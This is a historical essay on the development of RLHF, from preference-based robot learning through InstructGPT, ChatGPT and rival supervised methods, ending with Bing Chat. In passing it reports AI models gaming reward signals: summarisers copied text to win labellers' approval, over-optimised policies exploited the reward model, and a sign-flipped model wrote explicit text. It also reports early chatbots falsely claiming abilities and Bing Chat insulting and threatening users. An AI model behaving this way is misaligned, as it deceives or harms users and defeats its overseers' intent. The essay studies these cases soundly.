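Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as the 2012 and 2014 work of Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson and colleagues. They adapted the idea of choosing questions based on the reward model's uncertainty from the Darmstadt research on robot grasping. They described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and using it to teach much more complex behaviour.

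*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016), a paper from Darmstadt, may have been the nearest predecessor. Its method repeated four steps: estimate a reward from comparisons, improve the policy by reinforcement learning, collect new behaviour and ask for new comparisons. The method did not need a model of how the environment responds to each action, a requirement that had limited earlier methods. It also restricted how much the policy could change in one update, as did the algorithm that OpenAI and DeepMind used for robots. But its reward was a weighted sum of features, and the preferences came from the hidden score.

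| | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Whole runs | Short clips from the same start | Whole runs | Short clips, usually from different starts |
| Judge | Formula | Program that knows the target policy | Hidden score | Mostly paid contractors |
| What the program learns from the answers | Weighted sum of states | Likely target policies | Weighted sum of features | Three neural networks |
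| How it finds a policy | Search among candidates | Picks the most probable target | Reinforcement learning | Deep reinforcement learning |
| Comparisons | About 15 | 25 to over 500 | One per round after the first | 700 to 5,500 |

Switching to short clips let Christiano and colleagues collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, using less than ten times as much human time. Akrour's group had already noted in 2012 that an expert might like or dislike a run because of some part of it, and had proposed learning preferences about fragments as future work.

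Unlike Wilson and colleagues, the 2017 team did not start both clips from the same situation, which made some comparisons harder to interpret. A contractor might see a robot doing well from a bad position beside one doing badly from a good position. For Atari, the instructions told people to ignore how the player had got into its starting situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

The neural networks made the largest technical difference. The Atari reward model took in four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and learned which patterns mattered, so nobody had to list states or features beforehand. This also made the reward model harder to train, which is why the team needed several networks, precautions against overfitting and a steady supply of new comparisons.

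### How much of the advance was deep reinforcement learning

NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published its three reviews. One reviewer called the problem important and expected the paper to get a lot of attention. Another thought it a trivial extension of existing methods to larger problems, with no major difficulties to overcome. The third called it "rather incremental" and too similar to the 2016 work by Wirth and colleagues, and was less enthusiastic if the main novelty was "just using a NN" (neural network) and moving to harder tasks.

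The sceptical reviewers were right that much of the method was already available. Other researchers had published the two reinforcement learning algorithms in 2015 and 2016. The team used settings that were known to work and adjusted only one, which controlled how much the robots explored. The Atari and robot tasks were standard benchmarks from OpenAI's public toolkit. Even a hundred Atari runs on the rented machine would have cost about $2,500, which many university groups could have afforded.

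Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of a recent trend of applying deep networks to reward learning and imitation, and cited several examples from 2016 and 2017. Other researchers had already used deep networks for inverse reinforcement learning. Within a few years, someone would probably have tried using them to learn from comparisons, and the Darmstadt group was well placed to do it.

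But "trivial" is too strong. A reviewer who has seen a working system can easily underestimate how hard it was to build. Deep reinforcement learning is unstable even with a fixed reward, and this method added a reward that changed constantly and that the policy could exploit. The failures in Pong and the fake grasp show that simply combining the two techniques was not enough. The team also had to hire contractors, write instructions and build a website to serve the clips. Nobody in preference-based reinforcement learning had done this kind of work on that scale, though it was not deep science.

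The advance therefore owed much to deep reinforcement learning, and the rest came from paying people for large numbers of judgements. The algorithms were publicly available by 2016, so a long delay without OpenAI and DeepMind is unlikely, though the date would still have depended on someone deciding that the experiment was worth doing.

### Safety and usefulness

Christiano and colleagues begin the paper with a practical motive. Deep reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where the reward was clear, and they write that overcoming this limit would greatly expand its impact. In the next paragraph they connect the difficulty of defining rewards to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". They cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda that Christiano and Dario Amodei had written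 with four others.

Both announcements emphasised safety. OpenAI called the method a step towards safe AI because it removed the need for people to write goals by hand, and said that getting a complex goal slightly wrong could be dangerous. DeepMind presented the work as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. At the time, OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to join.

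Amodei gave a fuller account a few weeks later to Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Many of his colleagues cared about long-run safety but doubted that useful work on it was possible yet, and he wanted to show them that it was. Some were persuaded. Others replied that this was machine learning and they didn't see how it related to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Asked whether safety work might delay useful technology, Amodei said "maybe it accelerates progress a little bit", though he thought the effect was probably minor.

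His colleagues' reaction suggests that researchers who were not motivated by safety could have done the work too, if it looked like ordinary machine learning to them. Amodei wanted safety research to be valuable as machine learning. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him that July, gives his reason for not leaving it to industry, which is that companies will tend to underinvest in safety research because it pays off more in the long run than in the short run. He added that there were more promising research directions than researchers, so which ones got explored depended heavily on what people happened to find interesting. If that is true, a good idea can go unexplored for years without anyone having rejected it.

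### Did researchers think it was impractical?

Christiano recalled years later that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. He said many researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, thought so too. His account rests on private conversations, and he made it public while defending the value of his own work. It also seems hard to reconcile with the existence of preference-based reinforcement learning as a field.

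But researchers in that field mostly assumed that human judgement was expensive and tried to use as few answers as possible. Because deep networks needed a lot of experience, anyone who accepted that limit could reasonably have concluded that training them on human feedback would be impractical.

The recollection is therefore believable if it refers to large-scale training. The sceptical reviewers don't contradict it, because they were judging an experiment that had already worked. Most researchers seem to have been wrong about the price, and a single experiment costing about $60 a game was enough to correct them.

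Christiano had an unusual reason to run that experiment. He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and saw it as the simplest version of a larger plan, in which AI systems would eventually help people judge work too difficult for them to evaluate alone. He could not test the more complex versions until the basic one worked. Even so, he considered using only simulated feedback, as most of the robotics researchers had done, until Amodei convinced him that feedback from real people would make a stronger case.

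## How OpenAI carried the method to language models and ChatGPT

After the 2017 experiment, Christiano wanted to repeat it with language models, which he saw as the most important setting for studying the method. His larger plan required systems that could explain their work to the people judging it, and a robot trained to do backflips could not do that. He hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and to have AI systems helping the human judges by the end of that year. He later said that both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

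The first attempt came in mid-2017, when Alec Radford, later the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers, helped Christiano build a prototype. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was not yet available, so they used an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who won. He was more convinced than Christiano that they should work on language, and in 2018 he started a larger team. The team had to build much of its own software because colleagues were still developing GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

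### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In two of their four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book. Paid labellers picked the most cheerful of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

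About 5,000 human choices were enough for each task, and four times as many brought no improvement. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on the scores of a program that recognised positive Amazon reviews. People preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, so collecting human judgements was worthwhile even though an automatic measure of cheerfulness existed.

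The other two tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts. With 60,000 human labels for each, the model mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Simply copying the first three sentences of the source beat the model on both tasks.

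The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and labellers can work quickly if they mainly check for copying. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries from the model trained on labellers' choices were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. So the labellers were rewarding accuracy, but their choices did not match what the researchers meant by a good summary. When choosing the best of four, labellers and researchers agreed only about 40% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and random picks would have agreed 25% of the time.

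Such problems were harder to catch because the team had collected judgements continuously during training, as in 2017. By the time anyone identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect judgements in batches in future, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trained.

### The penalty for drifting away

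A language model trained only to raise the reward model's score soon stops writing English. Without any restraint, one of the 2019 models continued a love story with strings of words such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The trained policy gives that answer with probability π(y|x), and the original model gives it with probability ρ(y|x). Suppose the original model gives an answer 1% of the time and the policy gives it 10% of the time. The ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so if β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from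 another.

The best possible policy under this rule multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to add up to 1. If the original model gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a lively one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1, the result depends heavily on β:

| β | Dull answer | Lively answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
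| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

A higher β keeps the trained model closer to the original. With a low β, the trained model follows the reward model almost completely, which is risky because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have judged. The penalty also preserves some variety in the answers, since a model that always gave the same answer would be far from the original.

Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory and in 2019 with chatbots. One of the main additions to the 2017 human feedback method therefore came from outside safety research.

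A programming error showed how well the penalty preserved fluency. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while it was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

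The team gave both practical and safety reasons for the work. They argued that imitation cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes on its own, and that automatic scores are poor substitutes for human judgement. They also expected safety methods such as debate to require people and AI systems to communicate in ordinary language.

### Summaries good enough for a product

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed how they managed the labellers more than the algorithm. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers now agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

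The team trained on Reddit posts, whose opening sentences usually make a poor summary. Its models had the same design as GPT-3, OpenAI's next language model. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. The team collected 64,832 comparisons, about 80 times the number of translations the Heidelberg students had rated two years earlier.

People compared each model's summary with the one that the Reddit user had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by RLHF 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did even better, though partly because it wrote longer summaries, which labellers liked. Length explained about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size. With length taken into account, people still preferred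 its summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without having trained on any.

Stiennon and colleagues then varied the penalty to test how optimizing a policy more strongly for the reward model's scores affected its summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually, the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

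The labellers worked for thousands of hours, and the team could not afford to buy an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries for the supervised models to imitate. Those models learned instead from what Reddit users had written about their own posts. The experiment shows that RLHF beat the supervised training then available, but it does not show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations. Translation researchers had faced the same choice in 2018, and their estimates favoured demonstrations.

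The main motive was still safety. A false statement in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but Stiennon and colleagues expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. Christiano nevertheless recalled polishing the result until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and this effort became a separate team led by Ryan Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the 2017 experiment, took over his team.

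### InstructGPT

In 2020 OpenAI began selling developers access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that continues whatever text it receives. It might respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers had to design prompts carefully to get the output they wanted, so a model that followed instructions would be easier to sell.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they built one. They called it InstructGPT and trained it in three stages, with about 40 contractors:

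1. GPT-3 learned to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their preferences. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so one ranking of nine answers provides 36.
3. The model from the first stage practised on 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model's score and the penalty for drifting as its reward.

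The third stage used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The summarisation projects had also used PPO.

Most of the prompts used to train the RLHF version of InstructGPT came from customers trying out earlier versions, which OpenAI had trained only by supervised learning on demonstrations.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt. They also compared every model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter model that had completed only the first stage of training. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better in these comparisons than GPT-3 with 175 billion.

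This is the paper's most famous result, but it doesn't isolate RLHF, because the small model had also learned from demonstrations. A better guide is that the full-size InstructGPT model beat the full-size supervised model 73% of the time. Even this includes the effect of extra human work, since the supervised model had learned from the demonstrations alone and InstructGPT had the rankings too. Still, it is a substantial margin between two models of the same size.

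When asked to work from a given text, InstructGPT also invented facts less often than GPT-3, in 21% of cases instead of 41%. But it got worse at some standard language tests, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". Raising the penalty did not solve this, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which it predicted the next word of ordinary text, reversed most of the decline.

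Training the full-size InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, 4.9 for the supervised model and 60 for the full-size InstructGPT. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. The researchers argued that spending more on this kind of training was a better investment for OpenAI's customers than building a larger model.

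That is a commercial argument, but InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. The team wanted to test its methods on real users and regarded RLHF as a building block for controlling much more capable systems. It also worried that companies would avoid safety techniques that made their models worse, so a method that made a product more useful suited its aims. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to.

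### How Schulman's team built ChatGPT

ChatGPT came from a different group. Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, led the reinforcement learning team that developed it, according to a University of California profile by Manke. He told Robin Chauhan, host of the *TalkRL* podcast, that GPT-3's intelligence had astonished him and that he considered making language models useful "the next frontier". He also said, as robotics researchers had a decade earlier, that outside a simulator nobody can simply write the reward as code.

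His team's first major project of this kind was WebGPT, a language model that searched the web and answered questions with citations. The team wanted to fix GPT-3's tendency to produce plausible nonsense. They started with trivia and moved on to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The citations also let the human judges, who often knew nothing about the subject, check an answer against its sources.

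Schulman described the training method as an adaptation of earlier work on learning from human preferences. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang worked on the 2020 summarisation paper and InstructGPT, and also co-wrote the WebGPT paper. The team therefore inherited RLHF from safety researchers, along with some of the people who knew how to make it work.

People tend to ask follow-up questions, so the next version had to hold a conversation. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said the team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. For most of that year it was a side project. InstructGPT and its successors were OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort because customers were using them. When GPT-4 finished training in August, its first instruction-following versions were so impressive that "people forgot about chat for a little while".

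Schulman's team kept going and eventually combined its conversation data with the data from the instruction-following project. He told Patel that chat had an unexpected advantage, because labellers had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave but found it hard to say what a helpful continuation of a piece of text should look like. Their judgements made the model more consistent in character and more accurate about what it could not do. Early versions had claimed to send emails or order taxis, and about 30 examples were enough to fix this. The team played down the web browsing because the model had already learned so much.

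Leike told MIT Technology Review's Will Douglas Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year before ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT added a conversational format and a web page where anyone could try it. Schulman thought an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, if people corrected the model's answers and retrained it several times.

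OpenAI's product staff handled the release. The company had set up an Applied group in 2020 to turn research into products. The group's former head of engineering says in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work* that he managed its engineers through ChatGPT's launch and growth. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes the launch on 30 November 2022 as so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Staff who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

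Schulman's motives are harder to classify. One of Christiano's critics considered Schulman a safety-motivated researcher, but Christiano replied that Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's interviews mostly support Christiano's view, though WebGPT's aim of making models truthful fits both descriptions. Nothing in Schulman's account of ChatGPT suggests that the project needed concern about advanced AI to get started.

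### Which steps needed safety researchers

| Period | Step | Who did it | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | LSTM prototype | Christiano and Radford | Safety |
| 2018–2019 | RLHF on GPT-2 | Irving's team | Safety and better language systems |
| 2020 | Summaries | Christiano's team | Mainly safety |
| 2020–2022 | InstructGPT | Lowe, Leike and the Alignment team | Safety, tested on customers |
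| 2021–2022 | WebGPT and ChatGPT | Schulman's team | Usefulness and truthfulness |
| 2022 | Launch of ChatGPT | Applied group | Product release and user feedback |

Safety researchers mattered most before 2020. Early work had produced a failed prototype and a summariser that did worse than copying three sentences from the article. Those results would not have impressed a product manager, and OpenAI had no language product to improve. The researchers continued because their longer-term plans depended on the work, and they learned important practical lessons, such as how to instruct labellers and how strongly to optimise for the reward.

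Once GPT-3 had paying customers, the case for the method no longer depended on safety. The Alignment team did the work on InstructGPT, but by 2021 a product team would have had good reason to try something similar. Most of what it needed, including the language models, PPO and the KL penalty, was available from ordinary AI research.

### How other laboratories got RLHF

Anthropic got RLHF from its founders. Former OpenAI employees started the company in 2021, among them Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on both the 2017 experiment and the 2019 language paper. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic by the time the paper appeared. In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic described its own assistant trained with RLHF. OpenAI also drew on Anthropic's work, as Ouyang and colleagues based their standard of "helpful, honest, and harmless"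 on a 2021 paper by Askell and her new colleagues. Because Anthropic's early use of RLHF continued the OpenAI work, it provides little evidence of what an unconnected company would have done.

DeepMind had been OpenAI's partner from the start, and the two laboratories published another study of RLHF on Atari games in 2018. After moving from OpenAI to DeepMind, Irving was a senior author of the paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that DeepMind described in September 2022 but did not release. DeepMind was drawing on the same small group of safety researchers as OpenAI, but it wasn't copying OpenAI's success, since ChatGPT came out two months after the Sparrow paper.

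Google researchers outside DeepMind had built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA without RLHF. Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind in April 2023, and the combined laboratory used RLHF for the Gemini models it announced that December. By then Google could draw on both DeepMind's experience with RLHF and the example of ChatGPT.

Of these four companies, Meta had the weakest personal connection to OpenAI's safety team. It used RLHF for Llama 2, the chat model it released in July 2023. It didn't need to hire anyone from OpenAI to learn how, because Ziegler and colleagues had published code, Stiennon and colleagues had published their comparisons, and the InstructGPT paper described the whole procedure. Meta's case is good evidence that an ordinary technology company would adopt RLHF once others had shown that it worked, but it can't show whether Meta would have developed the method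 itself. None of the four companies had released an RLHF-trained chatbot to the public before ChatGPT.

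## Chatbots built by supervised training instead

A company can use people's judgements to improve a chatbot without any reinforcement learning. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning on answers that people have written. The company can also let the model write the answers, ask people to rate them, and fine-tune the model on the top-rated ones, which saves people the work of writing. Or, while people are using the chatbot, it can have the model draft several replies, score them with a program trained on human ratings, and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

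Unlike RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers does not use information about how bad the other answers are. Suppose raters see a good answer, a dull one and a threat. Fine-tuning on top-rated answers keeps the good one and discards the other two, so the model learns nothing about which of those two is worse. In RLHF, a reward model scores the threat far below the dull answer, and reinforcement learning then makes threats less likely. We might therefore expect supervised training to come close to RLHF on typical answers and fall further behind on the worst ones. That gap could decide whether a company launches a product at all. A chatbot that gives a million replies a day, 99.9% of them fine, still gives a thousand bad ones, and newspapers report on the bad ones.

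### LaMDA's rated replies

Google announced its chatbot LaMDA in 2021. *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built it. The largest version had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of web text and public conversations. Google then paid crowdworkers to chat with it and asked others to rate its replies.

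For quality, the team collected 6,400 conversations. Five people judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and the majority decided. Judging sensibleness alone would have rewarded noncommittal replies, since a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" had scored 70% on it. For safety, the team collected another 8,000 conversations, including some in which people tried to provoke bad replies, and raters checked each reply against a list of safety rules.

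LaMDA learned both to write replies and to predict these ratings. When a user typed something, the system worked in three steps:

1. It drafted several replies.
2. It discarded any whose predicted safety was below a threshold.
3. It scored the rest and showed the user the one with the highest score.

The score was

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that raters would approve. Suppose a user says that they love Eurovision, and the safety threshold is 0.9. With invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

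| Reply | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "Me too. I love Eurovision songs." | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.90 |
| A witty insult about one country's singers | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Discarded |

The insult would have scored 4.65 and been selected if the safety filter had not removed it. The team also used the predicted ratings to select training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, kept 800,000 and fine-tuned LaMDA on those.

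Larger models gave better replies even without this fine-tuning, but they were hardly any safer. Fine-tuning improved every measure. Raters found 92.3% of the final model's replies sensible, and Thoppilan and colleagues thought that matching this by size alone might take a model many times larger. They also had LaMDA answer questions about Mount Everest as if it were the mountain. 65% of its replies were helpful, compared with 18% for the model without fine-tuning. Some of that improvement came from a search tool, which LaMDA had learned to use by imitating crowdworkers as they looked things up.

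LaMDA therefore had the first two steps of RLHF, collecting ratings and training a model to predict them, but used selection instead of reinforcement learning. Google also had plenty of computing power, so adding reinforcement learning would have been a fairly small change. This is better evidence of what other companies could do than anything in the robotics literature.

Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning improved LaMDA's safety on average but left a "long tail" of inappropriate replies. Most of the people they asked to provoke the model found common problems and missed rare ones. When LaMDA played the role of Mount Everest, about 30% of its replies stated facts that raters could not trace to a known source. The team called their work a recipe for eventually making production-ready versions, so by their own account LaMDA was not yet a finished product.

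### Instructions without raters

Another Google team started from the same base model and collected no new human judgements. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote examples from 62 public datasets as instructions, using ten templates for each dataset. For example, a labelled film review became a request to say whether the review was positive or negative. Fine-tuning on such instructions is called instruction tuning, and the team named the resulting model FLAN. They had an ordinary product motive, which was to make language models useful to a broader audience.

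To find out whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, the team sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and left the type they were testing out of the training data. With the best-performing wording for each dataset, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both received an instruction and no worked examples. Training took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores.

Instruction tuning helped models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on unfamiliar tasks, but it hurt models with 8 billion or fewer. A team that tried it on a model the size of GPT-2 would probably have concluded that it didn't work. So this substitute became available only when very large models did, at about the time companies began to want it.

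FLAN's training data suited academic tests better than it suited customers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and on T0, a similar collection from another group, and tried the results on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They compared each model with the supervised baseline, which had learned from contractors' demonstrations:

| Model | Share of comparisons won against the baseline |
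|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data | 26.8% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN data | 29.8% |
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |

About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only 3.5% asked the model to classify something. Public datasets tend to have short answers that a program can mark, so a model learns little from them about writing a story. The baseline beat the FLAN version by about as much as InstructGPT beat the baseline, so better examples improved the product about as much as RLHF did. OpenAI's own labellers made these judgements and probably favoured the models trained on their work, but the difference is large.

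### The models OpenAI sold in 2022

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for developers. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) credits RLHF with the improvement, but according to a footnote, the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI later named FeedME ("Feedback Made Easy"). *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) describes FeedME as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI used it for both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, so for most of 2022 its customers were paying for instruction-following models trained without reinforcement learning.

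Hardly anyone outside OpenAI noticed that text-davinci-002 lacked RLHF, and even people who studied the model closely could not tell from its behaviour. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was written by someone who had spent months discussing the model's odd habits with dozens of people as effects of RLHF, without anyone correcting the mistake. A later post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deceiving people. One reply there argues that OpenAI never explicitly lied, although its documentation was easy to misread.

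But text-davinci-002 may have depended on RLHF indirectly. Leike said the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with few or none from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 learned partly by copying the best answers of RLHF models, which a company without RLHF could not have done.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. It came from the same series as text-davinci-002 but used RLHF, so comparing the two is the nearest thing to a direct test of the method. However, the newer model may also have had better data, because OpenAI said that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model.

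Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares text-davinci-003 with the older text-davinci-002 on labeling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Scale had supplied human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in a good result. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%. Without examples, text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 had done with them, while text-davinci-002 did much worse.

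This difference matters more for a chatbot than for a developer's tool, because a developer can write examples into a prompt once and reuse them, while a chatbot user just types a question. Scale also found that the newer model could write rhyming poems, which the older one largely failed to do. When the models explained their answers, human judges preferred the newer one about 75% of the time, even though only the older one had received an example. But the newer model was wordier. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it used 42 words on average, compared with the older model's 23.

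Ye and colleagues tested the two models on 21 standard academic datasets covering nine kinds of language task and found similar performance on most of them. The RLHF model did worse at judging sentiment and at recognising when two sentences mean the same thing. They concluded that RLHF made answers more like a person's without adding much to the model's understanding. A company could reasonably have sold either model, but neither study tested what happened when users tried to make the models misbehave.

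### Bing's chatbot as a test

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon posted conversations in which it insulted them, disputed plain facts and made threats. The LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* collected examples, and the discussion under it became the main public argument about the cause. People could trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules too, but it seldom threatened users unless they asked it to play a villain.

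One commenter proposed that Bing was running an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample conversations, without RLHF. The commenter argued that ChatGPT had been public for only two and a half months, which left little time to build an RLHF system from scratch, and that OpenAI was unlikely to share its own feedback data. The commenter also cited a description of the project by Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI work on it. She had mentioned fine-tuning, classifiers and thousands of simulated hostile conversations, but not reinforcement learning. Another clue was that Bing repeated itself the way untuned language models do.

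Another clue was that Bing's conversations tended to get steadily worse. Training on good conversations gives a model no examples of recovering from its own mistakes. After one strange reply, the conversation looks unlike anything in the training data, which makes another strange reply more likely. Suppose that a conversation has a 2% chance of going wrong at each turn and never recovers. The probability that it has gone wrong after n turns is

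1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is about 6% after three turns and 26% after 15. RLHF trains a model on its own output, so the reward model can penalise the second strange reply as well as the first.

Microsoft's account of the problem fits this pattern. A week after launch, the company said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, said that most conversations lasted one to three turns and that Microsoft had only recently discovered the drift in longer ones. He also blamed a fault that made the model lose track of who had said what.

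Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing used a version of GPT-4, as the commenter had said. The commenter treated the whole theory as confirmed, but Microsoft's confirmation didn't cover how the model was trained. Microsoft came closest to disclosing that on 1 March, when Parakhin wrote that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Microsoft had RLHF versions within weeks of the launch, but we can't tell from his remark whether the original model was one of them. Microsoft's silence, the short schedule and the model's behaviour make it reasonable to infer that Bing launched without RLHF.

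Even if the inference is correct, the lack of RLHF may not have caused the hostility. Other participants suggested that Microsoft had given Bing a more combative character, or that its hidden instructions made it suspicious of users. Bing could also search the web during a conversation, so it could find articles about its own bad behaviour and continue in the same style. Conversations that appear to date from November 2022 show similar hostility in an earlier trial version, so the rush to follow ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation.

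One of Christiano's critics saw Bing's chatbot as a test of the next best technology after RLHF and called the result economically unviable. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained it much less well than supervised methods allow. As evidence, he noted that it repeated itself, which he said even text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA did not do, though both were trained without RLHF.

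Christiano's reply undermines the claim that Bing shows the limits of supervised training, since better supervised models already existed. But it doesn't show that those models would have behaved acceptably after a public launch. Developers used text-davinci-002 mainly inside their own products, and the LaMDA paper reports a long tail of bad replies. With Bing, many curious and sometimes hostile people were trying to find its worst behaviour. Another participant in the discussion guessed that RLHF helped modestly in producing good answers and more in avoiding bad ones. The evidence from Bing is consistent with that guess but far too messy to establish it.

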